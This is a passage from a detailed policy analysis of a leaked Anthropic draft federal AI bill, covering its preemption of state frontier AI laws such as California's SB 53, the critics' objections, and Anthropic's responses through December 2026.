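| Whistleblower protection | Survives |

The published framework and the transparency report are the clearest losses, since both exist to tell the public about risk. The duty to follow the framework is harder to classify because it governs conduct rather than disclosure. California could argue that a preemption clause about disclosure doesn't cover that duty. But a single sentence of SB 53 requires developers to write, follow and publish the framework, and the duty to follow it has little content once the state can no longer specify what the framework must cover. A court would probably have treated the three duties as a single rule and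 displaced them all. How much Californians lost would then have depended on whether the federal law made developers follow their federal frameworks and how heavily it fined those that didn't.

On a narrow reading of the draft, California could have kept requiring the confidential summaries, its only regular reports on models that a company uses internally but has not released. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so they are not public disclosure, and they describe assessments rather than incidents. If the clause covered any disclosure of catastrophic risk, whether to the public or to officials, it would have preempted the requirement.

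SB 53's ban on false statements resembles consumer protection law, which the draft preserved. But the ban is more vulnerable to preemption than a general law against deceiving customers, because it applies only to frontier developers and only to what they say about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Losing it might have made little difference to California if the attorney general could still have sued under ordinary consumer protection law, though the penalties and the burden of proof might have been different.

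The draft would have preempted California's incident-reporting rule, including its 24-hour deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, which can be the local police, within that time. Rijo's account of the draft mentions only a federal deadline measured in days. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but unless the federal text had its own emergency deadline, California could no longer have punished a company that waited. State officials would have noticed the change more than the public would, because individual reports are confidential under SB 53 and only anonymised totals are published.

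Some provisions impose nothing on developers, so a federal law would have had little to displace. California could have kept accepting incident reports from the public, and its Department of Technology could have kept recommending changes to the law's definitions every year, though neither would have been much use without the main duties. CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing cluster, is unrelated to the subjects the draft preempted and depends on funding from the legislature.

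The whistleblower chapter would have survived if Cimino described the draft correctly. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing even without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

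Even this chapter would have covered less. It would still have protected employees who feared a catastrophe, but it also protects those who report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, and far fewer of those rules would have remained. An employee who discovered that a company had ignored its federal safety framework, but who could not point to a specific and substantial danger, would have needed the federal whistleblower provision or California's general whistleblower statute.

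### Illinois and New York under the same test

The draft would probably have displaced SB 315's audits, because they count as outside evaluation. Illinois would have gained little by arguing that checking a company's compliance is different from evaluating a model. The auditors check compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and the draft would have displaced most of those rules too. If Congress had passed the draft in 2027 with immediate effect, no company would ever have undergone an Illinois audit.

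The federal replacement for Illinois's audits would have been better in some ways and worse in others. Evaluators would have examined both the developer and its models twice a year, while an Illinois auditor checks compliance once a year. The limits on payment were almost the same, but Illinois requires auditors to have relevant expertise and forbids financial ties in either direction, whereas the draft would have let evaluators certify themselves. If Congress had made the draft a floor, Illinois would have had to decide whether the federal evaluations were "substantially equivalent" to its own audits. It could reasonably have concluded they weren't and kept its audits.

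New York would have kept less of its law than California or Illinois. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, and the bill would have preempted its framework, transparency and incident rules. The ownership filing might have survived, since a list of shareholders and contact details is not a disclosure about risk. The new office in the Department of Financial Services would then have had little to do beyond maintaining a register of the companies it was created to oversee.

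### State AI laws that were not at risk

Most state AI laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the draft would not have preempted them. The child-safety exception would have protected the provisions on minors in SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots. The civil rights exception would have covered an Illinois law against discrimination by employers that use AI in hiring. Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers that give notice of mass layoffs to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. This is a rule for companies that use AI, a category that Rijo listed among those the draft preserved.

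In a single bill, Massachusetts senators voted to regulate frontier AI, to make it a crime to create, possess or share AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, and to ban most robots equipped with weapons. Anthropic's draft would have displaced the independent evaluations in amendment 471 but left the abuse-material and robot measures in force.

Child-safety laws would have been somewhat more secure under Anthropic's draft than under the Great American AI Act discussion draft of June 2026. The June draft would have displaced state laws that specifically regulated the development of an AI model, but not laws about what happens after its release. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that a chatbot law would be easier to preserve if it regulated how companies offer chatbots to the public than if it required changes to how they train or test a model. Anthropic's draft protected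 state laws on the subject of child safety, so a state could probably have required a developer to train a chatbot differently to protect children, even though that is a rule about development.

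## The safety advocates' case: too little in exchange for state law

Most critics of Anthropic's draft objected to the exchange it offered. It would have displaced the states' main rules on catastrophic risk, and they thought the federal rules it offered in return were worth less. Hashim came closest to making the whole argument. To show how widely AI safety advocates had criticised the text, Hashim linked to posts by Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. Assembled from what several critics wrote, the argument runs:

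1. State laws are the only binding rules in the United States written for catastrophic risk from frontier models.
2. The draft would remove the most important of those rules.
3. The federal rules that replaced them would be weaker.
4. Nobody could strengthen the federal rules without a new act of Congress.
5. So Americans would be less protected than if Congress had passed nothing.

The critics' conclusion that the bill offers too little in exchange for state law follows directly if the federal rules were weaker from the start. If the rules were as strong as state law at first, the argument also depends on a prediction that states would have kept improving their laws and that Congress would not improve its own. This prediction matters because the draft compares fairly well with the only state law in force when the draft leaked.

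### The binding rules that exist

The claim about state law is nearly right. By June 2026 President Trump had signed an executive order on evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described the scheme as voluntary. Transformer reported in May that opponents of regulation had spent the previous year disrupting executive orders, pushing for sweeping preemption and stalling a federal framework.

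The federal government has some binding powers, including export controls. CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs* covered the Trump administration's decision to lift those controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Export controls apply to particular cases and don't tell developers in general how to manage risk. Cimino wrote that the draft would leave them in place, so they don't count as something gained in exchange for state law.

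Anthropic had itself argued for binding rules when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without the law's transparency requirements, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. In December 2025 it added that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. These statements support having a law more than having a state law, because a federal duty could have the same effect.

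*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that California's SB 53 lets a large company declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. ARI also expected that California might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases, because nobody outside the company has to verify its claims. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act, which then required reasonable safety protocols, but New York rewrote the act in 2026 on the model of SB 53.

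California legislators had also softened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies.

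These weaknesses reduce what the country would lose by giving up SB 53, but they don't make the draft a good bargain. ARI argued that Congress should not adopt SB 53 as the national standard, and someone who agrees can reasonably want a preempting federal law to be much stronger.

The three subjects the draft took from the states are the core of these statutes, which strongly supports the claim that it removed the most important state rules.

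### Evaluators competing to be lenient

Outside evaluation was the draft's biggest addition to what California required, so whether the draft offered enough in exchange for state law depends heavily on how good the evaluations would have been. Bullock expected them to be poor, arguing in a post Hashim quoted that evaluators would inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

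Two self-certified evaluators could both meet the statute's minimum requirements and still differ greatly in rigor. One might charge $3 million, want six weeks with an unreleased model and usually find problems, while the other charges $300,000 and works through a checklist in a week. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to hire the cheaper one, and wouldn't need to offer a bribe or make the fee depend on a good result. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the thorough evaluator can't lose many customers and stay in business, so it would have to shorten its tests or close. After a few rounds of six-monthly evaluations, most of the remaining evaluators could be lenient, even if nobody has lied.

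The draft as reported would create the conditions for this race, because evaluators could certify themselves, developers could pay them, and Commerce could not set standards for them. But "inevitably" seems too strong a forecast for a market that barely exists. Developers may want an evaluator that insurers, investors and large customers trust. Some evaluators also care about more than fees. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, questioned the methodology of a risk report even though it agreed that the risk was low.

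Concern for its reputation might lead a careful company to pay for a strict evaluator, but it would probably have less effect on a careless rival, which could hire a lenient one. Both would have complied with the law. A lenient evaluator could also leave the government uninformed because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the evaluator a company picked would probably be the government's only source of information inside it. If that evaluator missed a danger, Commerce might have no evidence to take to court. Nathan Calvin separately claimed that the draft made court orders harder to get.

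State law has some of the same weakness, because an Illinois developer can also pay its own auditor. The state's rules on competence and financial ties should exclude the worst auditors, but competent auditors could still win business by being undemanding. California requires no outside evaluation. So Bullock's argument is a good reason to discount the federal evaluations, but it doesn't establish that the existing state laws worked better.

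### Weaker than which state laws?

When critics called the draft weak, they were often comparing it with the FRONTIER Act. To show that the draft would leave the country less protected, they would have to compare it with the state laws it would have displaced, and the result depends on which state laws they include.

| State laws in the comparison | What the draft would have added | What states would have lost |
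|---|---|---|
| California's, in force in October 2026 | Outside evaluations every 180 days; coverage of models trained with a tenth as much computing; security duties | The power to tighten the rules; possibly the 24-hour deadline for emergencies |
| Also New York's and Illinois's, from January 2027 | Assessments of the models themselves, which Illinois's audits leave out | New York's rulemaking power; Illinois's annual audits, due to begin in 2028 |
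| Also the Massachusetts Senate's bill, if it becomes law | Little on evaluation; possibly stronger security duties | Evaluations at least every 120 days, with state standards for evaluators |

On paper, the draft looks stronger than California's law alone. Some critics complained that it dealt only with very large harms, but Cimino replied that the threshold came directly from California law. Mowshowitz thought the complaint was valid and had been equally valid when California set the threshold. He saw the old figure as a political compromise and thought the balance of power had since shifted enough to justify asking for a lower one. A threshold copied from California would not have made Californians less safe, though he may well be right about what Congress should do.

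The penalties are harder to compare because the draft left them blank or in brackets. A federal duty could be stronger or weaker than a similar duty in California, depending on the size of the fine.

Mowshowitz's overall verdict was more cautious than the argument's conclusion. Because the draft would have displaced so many state rules, he thought it was not obviously better than having no new federal law. That seems about right if the comparison includes the Illinois and New York laws. It is also enough to support the critics' case, since Congress should get something clearly better in return for taking powers away from the states.

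### Rules that only Congress could tighten

The rigidity objection is better grounded in the draft's text. Neither Commerce nor the states could have set standards, so only Congress could have, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a guess about the audit market. The role for states that Cimino later promised would have weakened the objection.

The rigidity matters more the faster AI changes and the slower Congress acts. Hashim cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had recently said that full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) might be achieved the following year. If Clark is right, rules that Congress passed in early 2027 could be out of date within months. Hashim called the draft's rigidity "indefensible" for a company that holds such views.

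In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic had written that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advances. Nat Purser's demand for a federal regime that can evolve is much the same.

LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that supporters of preemption would need several Democratic senators, seven when LawAI wrote, to overcome a filibuster, and that polarisation has made passing legislation harder than ever. LawAI was discussing a bargain over preemption, but a later bill to strengthen a weak federal law would face the same obstacle. States have moved faster than Congress. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for a stricter one.

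Congress showed signs of becoming more active in autumn 2026. On 7 October a House Democrat proposed a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. These were only proposals, but they make it harder to assume Congress would have ignored frontier AI for years after passing a first law.

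Hashim answered that passing this law would make a stronger one less likely, and that the draft could "slam" shut a policy window that felt wide open. This is plausible because many AI companies badly want to be free of state regulation, which gives safety advocates something to trade. Once Congress had given them that, those companies would have much less reason to accept a stricter federal law. A serious accident could still force Congress to act, but waiting for one is a poor way to update safety rules.

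Hashim also wrote that stronger state laws were "imminent". The best example was Massachusetts, where Anthropic, Encode and the advocacy group Secure AI Project supported the evaluation rules. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's state and local government relations, as saying that the bill "raises the bar on AI safety". OpenAI opposed the AI language and suggested that Massachusetts consider a requirement closer to Illinois's. The federal draft that Anthropic was circulating at the same time would have displaced the Massachusetts bill's central requirement.

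"Imminent" was too confident, at least about Massachusetts, where negotiators still had no deal in early December. If the Massachusetts bill fails, the federal draft would have done less short-term harm than Hashim feared. But it would still have kept states from trying again in 2027, when they might know much more about the risks.

### An objection to the price

Several of these critics would accept preemption in return for a strong federal law. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, while acknowledging that its preemption was mostly similar to that in Anthropic's draft. Hashim's outlet had called the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act discussion draft, the best AI bill yet, even though it would have overridden state laws on model development. LawAI, where Bullock works, assessed the same draft on its merits as a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill.

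Safety advocates had not always liked the deals they were offered. When Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry were pushing earlier for an override of state law, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposed a deal on preemption, as its title indicates. Transformer responded more warmly to the Great American AI Act, which suggests that its view depended on what the federal law contained.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Encode, then called Encode Justice, was one of the sponsors of SB 53, which stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. Losing local rules is a small sacrifice, since few cities could supervise an AI developer. But Encode evidently had no objection in principle to one government displacing another's rules in exchange for a law it wanted. Its argument therefore differs from that of state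 officials who oppose any federal override.

Hashim had praised parts of the draft, and Calvin acknowledged that it contained good provisions even in his later list of complaints against Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's summary. This makes it harder to dismiss the critics as people who would have attacked any bill from an AI company.

The safety advocates objected mainly to how little the bill offered in exchange for preemption, so Anthropic could have met much of their criticism without changing the preemption clause. If the bill had let Commerce license evaluators and update the standards they work to, the race Bullock warned of would have been much less likely, and the regime could have evolved, as Purser wanted. Hashim would still have objected to the obstacles to blocking a model. Alternatively, Anthropic could have kept the weak federal rules but let states set stricter ones. Mowshowitz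 might have accepted neither change, since he wrote that Anthropic seemed content with a kind of compromise he would now reject "even if the terms were good".

### The draft as an opening bid

Mowshowitz's worry about anchoring applies even if the draft was only a basis for discussion and Congress was never going to pass it. Negotiators often start from a text somebody else has written, and the first offer can affect where they end up.

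In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described negotiations already under way in Congress over trading preemption of state AI laws for online safety legislation. By mid-September, senators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and it would give courts a general standard for judging a developer's conduct.

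Anthropic's reputation could have made its draft particularly influential. A senator who wanted a duty of care might have had to justify demanding more than the company best known for supporting AI regulation had proposed. Opponents of regulation could have cited the draft as evidence that even the cautious part of the industry thought modest rules were enough.

This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how congressional staff would have used the text. The leak probably made the draft less useful as an anchor, because the backlash showed lawmakers they could not count on safety advocates to support a similar bill. The effect could also have been partly good, because staff might have copied the provisions Hashim liked without adopting the rest.

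## Anthropic's answer, from October to December 2026

Anthropic replied that it had only ever accepted preemption in return for strong federal rules, and that the leaked draft expressed this position badly. The company conceded more over the following weeks. In mid-October a spokesperson recommended the bill's policies to Congress, and a few days later Cimino promised to revise the preemption language. By early December Amodei was arguing that federal law should mostly leave states free to set stricter rules, though he did not promise a new draft.

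### The condition Anthropic set in June

In the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", The Next Web reported. The same month, it told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). This put Anthropic in open disagreement with President Trump, who was urging Congress to pass a law that would override state rules. Anthropic and the White House had already fallen out over military uses of the company's models.

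In June, Anthropic set a demanding condition for preemption by saying that Congress must not override state law without a strong enough federal statute. It did not argue that Congress should override state law once it had such a statute, so a federal law that matched the Framework and left every state law in force would have been consistent with its position. The company's call for "surgical" preemption suggests that it expected some override and could accept it, but nothing it published in June obliged it to put a preemption clause in its own draft.

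The June condition is also a useful test of the draft, because Anthropic chose it. The draft lacked the standards for evaluators that the Framework had called for, and its penalties were unfinished. The Framework counted AI that automates its own research and development as a fourth category of catastrophic risk. The draft listed only three, though Hashim credited it with separate provisions on automated research. The Framework would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", but the draft required the risk to be imminent.

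If Congress had passed the October text unchanged, the company's own test would probably have counted against preempting any state law. Someone at Anthropic could reply that the blanks would have been filled in, or that the security provisions made up for the gaps, and either may be true.

### Cimino's reply

Anthropic conceded none of this in its first public response. Its spokesperson told Politico that the company had been advocating the bill's proposals to federal and state lawmakers since June. According to Bot Mutiny, the statement continued, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

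Cimino published a longer and more careful statement a few days later. He described preemption as common in American law, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, but wrote that for AI safety it should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He thought common federal standards made sense for incident reporting and for what developers publish about their tests. He also pointed out that the draft left powers with the states and favored state law where the text was ambiguous.

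He then promised to update the language to better match the Framework. He wanted it to be clearer that states would keep an important role in two areas, standards for independent evaluators and a lab's capacity to shut down a model. Outside evaluation was one of the three subjects the draft took from the states, so this was a real concession. He defended the override on the other two, disclosure and incident reporting.

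Cimino's statement gives two tests for when an override is justified, and neither quite matches the June test. The first is that Congress must pass "a very strong federal standard". The second is that national policy should be "generally stronger and broader" than what individual states can enact. A bill could meet the second test without meeting the first. Almost any federal law is broader than a state law because it covers the whole country, and "generally" allows it to be weaker in places. Compared with California's law alone, the leaked draft was arguably "generally stronger and broader". It is much harder to call it a very strong standard, because most of it depended on evaluators for whom nobody in the executive branch could have set rules.

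Mowshowitz made the same objection more bluntly. He thought Cimino's answer was better than a full defence of the text, but said it "still seems unacceptable" because the draft was not a very strong federal standard. He also complained that Cimino was offering to fix specific marginal problems without acknowledging the central ones, which in his view included the decision to circulate the bill at all.

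The first complaint seems right to me in substance, and it does not depend on any particular reading of the preemption clause. Cimino could have made every revision he promised, and the bill would still have failed his own first test. The revisions would have reduced what the states gave up but done little to improve what the country got in return, apart from letting states supply the evaluator standards that the federal side lacked.

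### The votes that preemption was supposed to win

Cimino gave a political reason for including preemption even if Anthropic regarded it as optional. Some members of Congress, he wrote, have "deep reservations" about passing a law that does not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level, and anyone who wants a federal safety law has to deal with their concerns too.

This is a reasonable description of the bargaining. LawAI had described the other side of it when supporters of preemption were trying to attach an override to the annual defence bill. Earlier attempts had failed, and supporters needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so LawAI expected that a new moratorium on state laws would have a realistic chance only if it came with substantive federal AI policy. One group of legislators therefore wanted preemption but could not get it alone, and another was in much the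 same position with safety rules.

The argument is weaker for this clause. Members who want preemption would presumably have accepted a narrower version in exchange for something else, or at least have had to ask for the broad one, but Anthropic included the broad version in the text it handed over. The drafters left the findings empty and the penalties in brackets, and they could have left preemption open too if they considered it negotiable.

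The politics have also changed since September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They will decide which bills reach the floor, so satisfying the members Cimino originally had in mind matters less. But a Senate filibuster can still block a bill that has no Republican support, and the bill would still need either the signature of President Trump, who wanted Congress to supersede state rules, or enough votes to override his veto.

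Cimino's political explanation also fits awkwardly with what Amodei later wrote, because the clause's breadth can't have been both a deliberate concession to win votes and a drafting mistake. The two accounts could both be right if Anthropic wanted some preemption for political reasons and its drafters then wrote more than it wanted. The company's letter to Governor Newsom just before the leak, in which it supported court orders against risky models, is some evidence for this.

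### From "surgical" preemption to a floor

Amodei first addressed the draft in an October post on X. Nathan Calvin of Encode had listed nine things that he thought were inconsistent with Anthropic's professed concern for safety. The last was the draft bill, which Calvin wrote would preempt "significant parts of state law". The bill also included language apparently intended to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments. According to Mowshowitz, who reproduced the exchange, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this item better and took responsibility for it.

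Amodei rejected the broader charge and answered with his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, starting with its role in SB 53 and other state laws. He wrote that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous for it.

Anthropic's answer changed in substance on 30 November, when Amodei published a sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined federal legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and govern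 the pace of frontier development more generally.

Amodei's essay then addressed whether a federal bill containing all five should also preempt state law. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He cited the urgency of the situation as his reason.

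This change is bigger than it may look, because even surgical preemption stops states from going further than federal law on a few subjects, while a federal floor lets them set stricter rules. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft that would have displaced state law on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting in exchange for fairly modest federal duties. By the end of November, its chief executive was proposing much stronger federal duties and asking states to give up less in return. It is hard to hold the November position and still think the October draft offered a good exchange.

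Amodei can fairly say he warned in June that legislation would need to get stronger over time. The elections may also have mattered, since they came between the leak and the essay, but he did not give them as a reason.

The meaning of the November position depends heavily on the words "primarily" and "most". If the exceptions are disclosure and incident reporting, the two areas where Cimino had defended common federal standards, the position is roughly Cimino's promised revision under a more attractive name. If the exceptions are minor, such as the format for filing reports, it is close to what the critics wanted. The table below shows how some actual and proposed state rules would fare under each version. The entries in the last two columns are inferences from brief statements, not from statutory text.

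| State rule | Leaked draft | Cimino's promised revision | Amodei from 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour deadline for reporting an emergency | Displaced | Probably displaced | Allowed, unless reporting is an exception |
| Stricter contents for published safety frameworks | Displaced | Probably displaced | Allowed, unless disclosure is an exception |
| Qualifications for outside evaluators | Displaced | Allowed | Allowed |
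| Outside evaluations every 120 days | Displaced | Unclear, since he mentioned only evaluator standards | Probably allowed |
| Duty to be able to shut down a model | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |

The essay is firmer on liability. Amodei wrote that AI legislation should not weaken existing tort liability (the law under which injured people can sue for compensation), and that complying with the legislation should not by itself protect a company from a suit. According to Cimino, the leaked draft also kept state common law, so the essay's position is mostly the same as the draft's. Congress would still need to write such a rule carefully, because in *Geier* the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a tort suit despite a savings clause.

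Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both passages, though his own position is stricter. He would let federal law preempt state frontier safety rules only on the specific things it already covers, if at all. He sees more room for preemption on ordinary regulatory questions such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. Anthropic's draft did the opposite, displacing state frontier safety rules and preserving state child-safety laws.

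The essay did not win over everyone. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That overstates the resistance to the passage on preemption, which one of the draft's harshest critics had welcomed. Still, a federal floor will be difficult to sell to legislators who want fewer rules.

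### The December post

About a week after the essay, Amodei returned to the leaked draft in a long reply on X. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) has the complete text in Chinese and dates the post to 7 December.

凤凰网 does not name the critic Amodei was answering. Amodei thanks the critic and their colleagues for their work towards strong AI guardrails, so the critic was evidently somebody in AI safety advocacy. Judging only from the reply, the critic had apparently predicted that Anthropic would not support in practice the kind of law it was calling for in public, and argued that its past conduct had been inconsistent in the same way.

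Amodei responded to the prediction by saying that Anthropic would support the five elements in his essay, with federal preemption mainly as a floor, and that this would soon become clear. He responded to the argument about the past with a history of the company's lobbying since 2024, which included his explanation of the draft.

Some congressional offices had asked to see a more formal version of the Framework. Amodei told his team to go ahead, to show that Anthropic was serious and was not just using the Framework to look good in public. It also seemed to be the first time that federal AI legislation might be something other than pure preemption. He saw the text as one component of a long process to which many authors would contribute, not as a full proposal or even a first draft of what Congress should pass in 2027. Staff were working separately on turning his ideas about pacing into policy.

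He then accepted final responsibility for two mistakes. Anthropic had packaged the language in a way that made it look complete, so if it leaked it could easily be mistaken for a whole bill, and the text was too broad on federal preemption. He had not read it himself. He wrote that if this had been a major effort to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with legislators, but he called it a quick and pragmatic attempt.

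Amodei's most important admission was that the preemption clause was too broad. The October statements had left this unclear, because Cimino had called the wording imprecise, which could have meant that readers were misunderstanding a narrow clause. The company and its critics now agree on this point, although Amodei did not specify which state powers the clause should not have preempted.

It is believable that he hadn't read the draft, and this makes it less likely that he personally chose the broad clause. It explains less about the company. Lawyers had evidently worked on the document, so other people at or working for Anthropic had read it closely. They either thought the preemption clause reflected company policy or didn't notice that it didn't. Neither possibility is very reassuring, since Anthropic had said that preemption required a scalpel.

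There is also some tension in Amodei's explanation, because he wanted the draft to show that Anthropic was serious but played it down as never a serious attempt to pass a law. A congressional office that received statutory language from the company would reasonably have taken it as what Anthropic wanted. The spokesperson encouraged that reading in October by saying that Congress should act on the policies in the bill. Perhaps the spokesperson meant to separate the policies from the exact wording, which is possible to do, but the statement said that the bill represented those policies.

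Amodei also claimed that Anthropic advocates in every setting exactly what it sets out in its frameworks and essays. His own account of the preemption dispute contradicts this. If the June proposal was surgical and the draft was too broad, then for some weeks the company was giving Congress something different from what it had told the public. The difference may well have been accidental, and Amodei does allow for errors of execution, but the public learned of it only because somebody leaked the text.

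He asked advocates not to attribute every disagreement to Anthropic's commercial interests. He wrote that some disagreements come from the company's experience of training and releasing models, and gave the example of his preference that the government justify itself, for instance to a court, before it blocks a model. The request is fair when applied to blocking, where there are arguments on both sides, but it doesn't help with the preemption clause, which he was no longer defending.

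### The record on state laws

Anthropic's record on state laws before the leak is the best evidence of its good faith. It had opposed earlier attempts at preemption and supported state bills that would bind it. Amodei wrote in December that this was partly why some parts of the government had been hostile to the company.

In June 2025, the month before the Senate rejected the ten-year freeze on state AI laws, Amodei criticised the proposal in the New York Times. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that AI was changing too quickly for a ten-year ban, which could leave regulators with no active oversight. He wanted a national transparency standard because leading developers were publishing their safety policies voluntarily and no federal statute required them to.

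In the December post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic put substantial resources into fighting all of several further attempts at preemption. It also funded opposition to Leading the Future, an anti-regulation political group. He presented this period as mostly defensive, with the aim of stopping the worst federal overrides while getting at least some state laws passed as something to build on.

Amodei's account of SB 53 is consistent with this. He says Anthropic wrote a stronger draft early on, which was one of the inputs to the bill, but the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. After it passed, he says, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in other states, including Massachusetts, and he believes it played a key role in the Illinois law. Lawfare notes that he has also praised SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act for exempting smaller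 developers from burdens meant for the largest, although startups dispute that they escape the costs.

The earlier history is more mixed. Lawfare listed Anthropic at the time, alongside OpenAI and DeepMind, among the critics of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Amodei says the bill had no chance in its original form because every large company hated it. He says he spent weeks on it, wrote several alternative structures and most of the letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. The amended bill was still too strict for the other companies. Anthropic then sent a cautiously supportive letter, and Amodei called the governor.

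Some people in the AI safety community saw this very differently. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of lobbying "to kill and water down regulation" and of holding contradictory positions that keep moving towards OpenAI's. Both descriptions can be partly true, as they were with SB 1047. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill. Whether this was sabotage or an attempt to save the bill depends on whether Newsom would have signed the stronger version, and he vetoed the weaker one. The veto suggests that Amodei was right about the bill's prospects, but also that the amendments didn't achieve what he hoped they would.

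"Killing" regulation is a poor description of Anthropic's conduct since then. It endorsed the California and Illinois laws, and it supported the Massachusetts evaluation rules while its draft circulated in Congress. A company that only wanted to get rid of state regulation would have had little reason to help create so much of it. Anthropic's conduct is what one would expect if it were sincere, though it also fits a more cynical explanation, that Anthropic backs state laws to create pressure for a federal law it can then shape.

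I think this record is a weaker defense of the draft than Amodei suggests. Anthropic had fought attempts to override state law for little or nothing in return. That is consistent with accepting an override in return for something, which was the company's stated position all along. The critics complained that the draft offered too little in return, and a record of rejecting even worse offers does not rebut that.

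Amodei's 2025 argument also counts against the draft. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, quotes Amodei calling the ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument" and uses this to argue for a federal floor that lets states go further. If AI moves too quickly for Congress to block state regulation for ten years, it probably also moves too quickly for a ceiling that only a new act of Congress can raise. The draft was much better than the freeze because it would have put federal duties in place. But it would still have prevented states from responding if those duties proved inadequate, and Amodei had objected to the freeze for tying states down in the same way.

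### No new text

Anthropic had not published revised preemption language by Amodei's December post, seven weeks after Cimino promised to update it. The company could have privately sent new wording to the offices that had the first version, but Amodei's post makes this seem unlikely. He wrote that he was not sure whether Anthropic would draft legislative language again, and that doing so might not be the right way to work with Congress. He suggested that an informal framework, from which members could take ideas for their own bills, might be better.

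He committed to some kind of framework that includes the ideas in the second pacing essay. Anthropic will use it to decide which state and federal bills to support and where to propose amendments. He expects to be personally involved over the coming months.

Anthropic has good reason to take this approach, since its last attempt at statutory text went badly and legislators are supposed to write the laws. But the approach also makes the new position harder to check. The dispute arose because a principle that sounded narrow in June became a broad clause once somebody drafted it, and "primarily a floor" leaves at least as much room for interpretation as "surgical" did. The next real evidence will be how Anthropic responds when a federal bill with its own preemption clause is moving through Congress, especially whether it asks for amendments if the clause stops states from exceeding the federal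 rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

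## One national rule, or no override at all

Anthropic and its safety critics mostly argued about what Congress should give the public in exchange for overriding state AI law. Two other camps cared less about this exchange. The White House, many House Republicans and much of the AI industry pushed for a single national rule even when they had little federal regulation to offer in return. Many state officials and some Republicans in Washington wanted Congress to let states go further than federal law, however strong that law was.

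### The argument for uniformity

President Trump made this argument officially in an executive order he signed in December 2025. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the order assumes that a "patchwork" of state rules holds back innovation more than a light national standard would, and it aims to cut compliance costs, especially for start-ups. There is some logic to this, because a company with twenty employees can't assign a lawyer to every state capital the way a company with thousands can. Many state rules could therefore end up protecting the large developers that legislators meant to restrain.

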